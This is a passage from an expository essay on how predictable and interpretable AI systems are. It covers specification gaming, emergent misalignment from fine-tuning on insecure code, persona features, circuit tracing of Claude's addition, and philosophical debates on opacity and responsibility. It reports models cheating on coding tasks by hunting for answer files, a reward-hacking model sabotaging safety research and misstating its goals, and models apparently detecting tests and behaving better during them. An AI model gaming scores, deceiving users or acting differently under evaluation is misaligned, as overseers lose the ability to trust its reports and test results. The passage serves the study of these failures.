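One reading of these cases is that the machine did exactly what people told it to do, and they told it the wrong thing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which tested learning programs on small problems with deliberately incomplete rewards, takes a similar view and calls the programs' failures expected, since they had no built-in way to deal with such problems. The other reading is that training produced something nobody had asked for or built. In a progress report covering the summer of 2025, METR (2025) attributed the cheating it had found to misalignment, on the grounds that the systems were aware that cheating went against what people wanted.

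The first reading fits GenProg and CoastRunners. If it is right, people can predict much of a system's behavior without looking inside it, by studying how it is scored and working out the easiest way to score well. Someone with a map of the targets could have worked out that the boat would score more in the lagoon than by racing. This is still difficult, because the designer has to think of a loophole that the search can find by trying millions of things. Correction is fairly simple in principle, since the makers can change the scoring and train the system again. This eventually worked for GenProg, which produced properly repaired programs once researchers had closed the loopholes.

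CoinRun does not fit this reading, because its score was right. The claim that a machine does only what people tell it to do is still true of CoinRun's training procedure, a written program that followed its code. That procedure produced the trained network, but many different networks could have earned full marks in training. To predict which one they have, people need to test it in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior. To correct it, they need to change the training examples, because the score has no mistake in it.

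The recent language models seem to combine both faults. METR's scores gave o3 no reward, so METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training. In many runs of one task, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to find answers instead of working them out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. It interprets this as a shortcut that the models learned from training tasks that leaked the answers, and that persists where nothing leaks. On this account, a faulty score taught the models to cheat, and the habit carried over to tasks with sound instructions. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from the models' behaviour and not their training records, but this account would explain why telling o3 not to cheat had so little effect. Repairing the training tasks is also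 more urgent if the account is right, because learning to cheat on them may affect a model's conduct elsewhere.

Punishing detected cheating is a riskier remedy. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. Organisms soon evolved that passed by not copying whenever they received the test's inputs. He made the inputs resemble normal ones, but organisms then evolved that did the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Monitoring copying rates in the real environment finally worked. The organisms had evaded the test without understanding it, because Ofria removed only the fast copiers it caught and the others multiplied.

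METR fears a similar result if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, and suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring program instead. It found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect such misconduct. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less. Gray Swan's figure of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore mean that the model rarely cheats or that its cheating has become harder to detect.

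## Training on insecure code that changed a model's general conduct

In February 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley reported that language models they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. The finding gave some support to the worry that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may behave worse elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature.

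### Six thousand insecure programs

The researchers fine-tuned a model, which means they trained a finished model a little further on new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a coding request with a reply that consisted only of code with a security flaw. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also lets anyone with an account on the computer alter the copy. The requests did not mention security, and the replies contained no warnings.

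After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as the researchers had expected. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

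An unmodified GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for agreement with human values and one for coherence. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for the small GPT-4o-mini. These figures come from eight chosen questions, and Betley and colleagues accept that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

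For comparison, the researchers also trained models on secure code. These did not turn malicious, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not turn malicious either. The insecure-code models still usually refused such requests, so they had not simply lost their safeguards.

The most informative comparison used models trained on the same insecure code, but in replies to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not become malicious on the standard questions either. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Writing flawed code is helpful when a teacher has asked for it, but not when the writer slips it into a beginner's project.

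Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later qualified that result in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They asked models trained on the teaching version the same questions, but worded them like a request for class materials. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the plain questions. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. In GPT-4.1, then, the teaching request had confined the effect to certain contexts without removing it.

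### What researchers expected

Before releasing the result, the team surveyed researchers who did not know about it. According to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the respondents rated how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible results that included the real ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

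The respondents' surprise is fairly good evidence that the field had not foreseen this result, because recognising a likely outcome on a list is easier than predicting it unaided. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. But respondents answered before they knew the result, so hindsight could not have affected their answers. *On Emergent Misalignment* describes people on Twitter who said, after reading the result, that they had expected it all along.

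### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text by and about all sorts of people, and later training gets it to write as a helpful assistant. Evans suggests that insecure code can come from an assistant that is malicious in general or only when it writes Python. The training text contains many generally malicious characters and almost none who are malicious only in Python, so the model can more easily adopt the general kind.

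To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, we can give each character a starting share, multiply it by the chance that the character would write each training reply, and rescale the shares to add up to 100%, as in the boat-racing example.

| Character | Share before training | Chance of writing each insecure reply | Share after four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.8999% | 2% | 0.3% |
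| Malicious in general | 0.1% | 50% | 99.6% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.1% |

The replies quickly rule out the helpful character, but they cannot distinguish between the other two, which would write the same code. The generally malicious character started out 1,000 times as likely as the narrow one, and that ratio stays the same no matter how many insecure programs follow. CoinRun's training left the same kind of ambiguity, because no level distinguished getting the coin from going right. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) makes a similar point, that the training rewards malice in code and applies no offsetting pressure to behave well elsewhere.

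The same reasoning explains the result of the teaching comparison. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so training on those replies does not push the model away from the helpful character.

This account also suggests that if trainers mix in enough ordinary helpful conversation, the model should behave well in general but badly around code. If the narrow character has a 50% chance of writing each helpful reply and the generally malicious one has a 10% chance, each reply multiplies the narrow character's relative odds by five. Starting from odds of about 1 to 1,000, the narrow character leads by about three to one after five replies.

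Dubiński and colleagues found much the same in practice when they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When it was instructed to format its answers as a Python string, 25% of them were misaligned. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

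The arithmetic is simpler than the real process. It predicts an almost complete switch of character, but the original GPT-4o experiment produced malicious answers only a fifth of the time. Evans describes the result as a mixture, in which the model sometimes shows its old helpful persona and at other times various bad ones. He also says that nobody has fully explained the result, because neural networks are quite able to learn narrow habits.

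### Looking for the persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these characters inside the network. They compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes while it works on a text, before and after fine-tuning. They used a second program to split the activations into 2.1 million features, each tending to become active on a particular kind of text. They then took the 1,000 features that had risen most on the test questions and tried steering with each one, which means adding more of that feature to the activations while the model runs.

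Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than its rise in activity alone, which could have been a by-product of training. Several of the other nine features were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

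Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which conveys far less about how to be malicious than thousands of written replies do, so they took the o3-mini result as a sign that training had drawn on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

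Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest had half a billion weights, and that one with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. A very simple adjustment to a single table of weights was enough to produce the effect. Soligo and colleagues also found similar directions for misalignment in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress bad behaviour in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this does not show whether the same components cause the behaviour in each model.

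In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tried to trace where the features come from. They steered four models with public weights, and single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

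*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two ways of putting eight examples of bad advice into a model's prompt, without training the model on them. About a third of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned when the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1% when the same advice appeared as documents. This fits the persona account, because the advice seems to matter most when it is presented as the assistant's own conduct.

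*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it cannot be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues got strong effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues got them in a model that had not been trained as an assistant at all. The second result is less certain, because that model answered everything in code, and it was sometimes hard to tell an insecure program from a malicious reply.

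### Learning to cheat at Anthropic

The original experiment was artificial because the researchers had chosen bad code on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more realistic case. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's researchers had trained a Claude model with rewards on coding tasks, much as the company normally does, but that loopholes in some of the tasks allowed specification gaming. As the model learned to cheat, it developed other kinds of misconduct unrelated to the tasks.

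When the researchers used this model as a coding assistant on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

Cheating does not always lead to such broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

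Anthropic addressed this by changing the training prompt to say that cheating was allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the spread, according to Dubiński and colleagues. It works like the request for teaching materials. If the instructions permit cheating, an obedient assistant might cheat too, so the training does less to reinforce a malicious character.

Inoculation can also leave triggers behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved much better when given no instruction, but harmless instructions, such as telling it to be a truth-seeking AI, brought the misalignment back. Anthropic's method may have less of this problem because the model learns from its own answers. When GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself,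 repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers. After training on its own answers, harmless instructions and instructions opposite to the training one no longer triggered misalignment.

Anthropic has also encountered the problem. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the company used internal models trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which nobody had intended or noticed at first.

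### Repair and measurement

Retraining can remove most of the misalignment, but the standard questions can miss what remains. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on secure code, and 35 steps of four examples each reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when told to answer in the coding format. That rate is low, but it is about ten times the rate without the format.

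Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced the original effect, and 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it so well that further risky advice did little. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. They tested only one model, so this is a partial challenge and not a failed replication, but it shows that an effect of answer length can be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

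The rate of misalignment also depends on how researchers count it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the same answers gave quite different rates under another judge or threshold. Its own benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, and almost none of the misbehaviour appeared when they trained the models on good answers to the same prompts instead. So the effect is real across many models, but two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers think the cause is still contested, because each explanation rests on a different combination of models and data.

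### Whether the change is abrupt

The word "emergent" connects this work to an older dispute about what people can predict as models grow. Scaling laws relate a model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve, so developers can estimate a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. In 2022 Wei and colleagues pointed to abilities that did not follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not.

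In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the abruptness comes from the measure. Rao and colleagues summarise the point as saying that a continuous measure can show a smooth rise where a coarse one shows a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

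| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column improves steadily, while the second stays close to zero and then rises sharply. Someone who needs the whole answer still sees a sudden jump, but a developer who watched the first column could have predicted it.

Tests for emergent misalignment can miss gradual change, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. A typical answer's score could fall from 90 to 35 without changing the measured rate much. Betley and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to particular malicious words rose steadily during training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. The test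 detected misalignment only when bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Some of the dispute is now about the word "emergence". The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* notes an objection that machine-learning researchers use the word too broadly, but defends it because the effect is stronger in larger models. That supports a trend with size better than a sudden threshold, especially as Turner and colleagues found some misalignment in very small models. Schaeffer's argument still influences researchers, who now look for a smoother measure before they call a change abrupt. Rao and colleagues object that alignment has no smooth and well-calibrated measure, so whether this effect appears abruptly is still partly an open question.

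But a smooth curve helps predict a behaviour only after someone has decided to measure it. A better measure would not have helped the researchers in Betley's survey, because nobody had thought to ask a code-writing model about Hitler.

### What the mechanism lets people foresee

The persona account makes some results predictable. A developer can expect trouble from training data in which the assistant harms people who did not ask for it, and less trouble if the prompts make the same behaviour legitimate. The developer can also guess that a hidden problem will appear on prompts that resemble the suspect data, and test the model on those.

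The training data is much less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave. The teaching examples left a clear trigger in GPT-4.1 and hardly any in GPT-4o, for no known reason. Even copies of one model can differ. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and varied only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Later they told the copies to be funny when roleplaying and asked for their names. Some never claimed to be Hitler, and others did so up to 90% of the time. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the data alone, so someone would have to test each copy.

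Watching the features might give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the training examples, without the questions that had revealed the malice, and the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 that rose most. But to find out which of these cause misconduct, they had to steer the model and watch for a behaviour they already knew about. They do not know how well that step would work for misconduct that nobody has thought of yet.

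## How a language model adds two numbers, and what inspection can show

Wang and colleagues searched inside GPT-4o for the cause of misconduct they had already seen. Researchers at Anthropic have used similar tools to study how a model does ordinary tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and traces, among other things, how it adds 36 and 59. It is easy to predict that a model that adds correctly will answer 95, but much harder to explain how it reaches that answer.

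Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds two numbers neither by recalling the answer from a huge memorised table of sums nor by carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

### Two paths to 95

The model adds along several paths at once, which fall roughly into two groups. On the approximate path, features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. These features resemble those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates one for sums ending in 5. The last stage combines the two results to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

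Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path's estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 91 or 99 still gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85, because 85 is closer. If this simplified account is right, some of the model's mistakes should be off by exactly ten. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so that wrong answer alone would not show which method produced it.

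The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, show why the network needs such a step. A feature adds up what each digit contributes and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, here zero. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair of digits that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Let u₁ and u₂ be the contributions of a first digit of 1 or 2, and v₃ and v₄ those of a second digit of 3 or 4. Then

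(u₁ + v₄) + (u₂ + v₃) = (u₁ + v₃) + (u₂ + v₄)

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Separate features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem.

The model uses the same table entry, for 6 and 9, outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal Polymer, the entry helped the model predict the year, 1995. The model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

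Researchers have found clean digit-by-digit procedures, rather than such a patchwork, in small networks trained only to do arithmetic. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts these procedures with Claude's "bespoke" method.

### How the researchers traced and tested the paths

A single neuron, one of the network's basic units, often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It has 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active on any one token. The researchers worked out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

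They then ran the sum. The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, so they added error terms to make up the difference, although nobody can interpret these terms. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information it moves from each earlier token to the current one. With all this held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

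influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it, so the researchers could trace the answer back to the digits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removed the weaker ones and the researchers grouped similar features by hand.

The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis, because the substitute might reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the original model by reversing particular groups of features while it did the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the exact path but left the rough path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered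 91. The test is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence that the researchers understand what happens within each.

### The model's own account, and people's

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to do arithmetic as training adjusted its weights. Claude's explanation was false, but nothing suggests that the model had access to its true method and hid it. Developers also report that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is not a reliable guide to how it reached the answer. Anthropic found that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard problem,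 sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

People make the same kind of mistake. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

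Findings like this support the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues, who argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, not by describing what happened in her brain. If that is enough from a judge, they argue, it is unfair to demand a complete account of a machine's workings.

This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a machine for its opacity and give the job to an equally opaque person, but it is no reason to believe the machine's explanation. A judge's reasons are useful even if they leave out part of what caused her decision, because a higher court can review them and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. Claude's account of carrying the 1, by contrast, would not help anyone predict how it does the next sum. It can also be reasonable to hold machines to a higher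 standard when that standard is easier to meet. For example, researchers can reverse a feature in a model and run the same sum again, which they cannot do with a judge.

### How much the tracing leaves unexplained

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They write that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute's reconstruction error averaged 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect copy of the activity in the layers it replaced. These figures describe the method in general, so they do not measure how much of the model's calculation of 36 + 59 remains unexplained.

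The method also shows what information the model moved between tokens, but not why it moved it. This matters little for the sum, but in other cases it leaves the main step unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their diagram showed that the model chose B because it had marked B as the correct answer, but not how it had identified 1945 as the correct year.

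Labels can be wrong too. The researchers first took the feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums usually followed it in the texts. They were able to correct the label because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Features about refusing a request have no such complete list of cases to test, and the researchers expect worse mistakes there.

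Findings about one model also may not apply to others. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Before it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line ending in "habit". But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the open Qwen-3 models often completed rhyming couplets with little planning of this kind. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) aims to test the claim on open models, and notes that the original study gave no figures for how strongly the researchers had changed the features.

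### Kinds of opacity

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company may keep a system secret, people may lack the skill to read it, or the system may work on a scale and in a way that does not match human reasoning. Secrecy was the main reason postmasters could not understand Horizon. Anthropic also keeps Claude's weights secret, but its own researchers, who had both the weights and the skill, still needed new tools to find out how the model adds.

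In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave a stricter definition of opacity while writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if that person could never know all of it, given the kind of being they are. By this definition, opacity depends on the observer, so a process that is opaque to people might not be opaque to a much faster mind.

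Whether Claude's addition is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. Nobody can follow billions of multiplications one at a time, but nobody follows all 47 million steps of the five-state Turing machine either, and a short description of the machine's behavior still explains why it stops. The paths to 95 similarly explain why Claude's answer ends in 5. However, the description of the Turing machine is exact, while the account of Claude leaves part of the computation unexplained because nobody can interpret it.

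### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. On the usual view, it is fair to blame people only for what they could know about and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so if an operator uses it as directed and it fails, the maker is to blame. But Matthias argued that if a machine keeps changing its own behaviour through experience, neither the maker nor the operator can predict it well enough to control it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

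The malicious answers from models trained on insecure code seem to fit this argument, since even specialists found the result highly surprising. But people can foresee that a system may do something unexpected without foreseeing what it will be. Others can therefore judge whether a company that chose to release such a system tested, monitored and limited it carefully enough. Rate predictability also matters, since a maker who knows that an agent cheats in one run out of ten cannot plead ignorance just because he did not know which run it would be.

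Discoveries also narrow Matthias's gap. The first people to fine-tune a model on insecure code could not reasonably have expected the result, but a developer who does the same today has a published warning. The gap remains for new kinds of harm from systems whose makers took reasonable care. The law can make the maker pay for such harm without finding anyone at fault, as it often does with defective products, but that leaves open Matthias's question of whom to blame.

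### Reliable processes and readable models

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people do not need transparency to be justified in believing a computer's results. Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. They were writing about simulations and named four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Programmers can check the code and compare its results with the world. They can also test whether the results hold up under different assumptions, look at the record of similar methods, and ask experts.

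Someone could test a language model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and then rely on its answers without knowing how it adds. Testing works less well when the cases that matter differ from the ones people have checked, as they did with SpamAssassin's date rule and Horizon's unexplained shortfalls.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use models they can understand for high-stakes decisions. She objected to the common practice of explaining an opaque model by building a second, simpler one. Nobody would need the original if the simpler model always matched it. If the two match only 90% of the time, the explanations are wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. The substitute model that Ameisen and colleagues built has the same weakness, so they checked its predictions on the original model.

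Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. She reported that this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used. A defendant can see at once whether the prediction used the wrong age, and can argue that his age should not count.

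Her argument is strong for data that fits in a table, such as ages and offences. It also applies to addition, since a pocket calculator adds by a rule people can read, and developers can have an agent use a calculator. But nobody has written readable rules for summarising a contract or holding a conversation, so the choice for that work is between a learned model and a person.

### Whether access to the weights is understanding

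In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called AIs white boxes and human brains black boxes, because developers can read and change every weight in a network. A training program can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then adjust all the weights at once. A parent or teacher can only choose some of a child's experiences and hope they have the right effect.

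In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critic replied that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what happens inside the network. He added that research that closed the gap would probably help people make AI more capable before it helped them make it safe. Pope answered that this missed his point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. He wrote that training with access to the weights gives better control than training without it, even if the trainer has no idea how the system works. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* objects to the sharp contrast between white and black boxes.

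Other writers make the critic's point by saying that models are grown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI systems are grown more than built. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as saying that people are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers understand the process that grows an AI but not the result. Clark (2025) writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that these systems contain something complex that "we can neither fully explain or predict".

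The metaphor is accurate in that nobody writes a model's weights, but it does not show that a model is dangerous. People relied on crops and dogs for thousands of years before they knew about genes. They had long experience with plants and animals that changed slowly, whereas developers replace their models every few months.

Belrose and Pope are right that a network is more open to experiment than a brain. Everything Anthropic learned about the sum depended on reading the model's activity, changing it and running the same input again. They are also right that a training program can improve a score without anyone understanding the result. But training this way controls only what the score measures on the training examples. CoinRun's training had full access to the weights and a correct score, and the program still learned to run to the right. The insecure-code models learned what their training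 examples contained, but also a good deal that nobody had asked for. To catch such side effects, people have to either think of the right test or inspect the model's internals.

### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a faster way to inspect a model's internals in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to write, now or later. They built it by calculating how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's later outputs, and averaging the result over 1,000 prompts.

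Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendencies from effects specific to one context. Suppose one change raises the score for "rabbit" by 3 in a single poem and has no effect in the other 999 prompts. Its average effect is 0.003. A change that raises the score by 1 in every prompt has an average effect over 300 times as large.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Wang and colleagues' persona features had also revealed a malicious character, but the lens produces words directly, so nobody has to label features first.

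Gurnee and colleagues found that the model has a small set of these word-like patterns and a much larger amount of automatic processing. When they suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to how people can describe a plan to go shopping but not how they adjust their posture. If addition is automatic, that would help explain why Claude described the wrong method, though the two studies examined different models.

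The comparison comes from global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on independent checking.

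During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected that it was being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that the test had not revealed. This is a problem for computational reliabilism, because a good test record is weak evidence about a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Here, inspection found something that counting failures would have missed.

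The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token and that the model is disposed to put into words. Its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. A complicated scheme would probably need the kind of reasoning that the lens can read, but a simple bad habit might operate entirely through the model's automatic processing, where the lens would miss it.

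The more often an inspection misses faults, the weaker a clean result is as evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 models have a harmful mechanism and that an inspection finds it in a quarter of them. It catches 50 and passes 950, of which 150 are harmful, so a model that passes still has a 16% chance of being harmful, compared with 20% before. If the inspection caught 90%, the chance would fall to about 2%. Lindsey and colleagues put their own method closer to the first case and wrote that a clean result would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Researchers can estimate how often an inspection misses faults by planting some in models and counting how many it finds, but faults that arise on their own in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

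## Cosmist and transhumanist arguments about designed minds

At best, inspection finds bad tendencies after training has produced them. For decades, some writers have hoped that people could avoid them by choosing a machine's motives when they build it. Many of these writers have links to transhumanism. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) describes this movement as including people interested in any technical or biological means of improving on humans.

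Some of them also call themselves Cosmists, a word with two modern meanings. Hugo de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, uses it for people who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), godlike machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than humans. He calls their opponents Terrans, from the Latin word for earth. For Ben Goertzel (2010), in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Cosmism is a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, and its main values are joy, growth and choice. Someone could share that philosophy and still doubt that building a godlike machine is wise. (Russian cosmism, the older movement of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, looked to space travel to perfect humanity and make people immortal.)

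### Choosing a machine's motives

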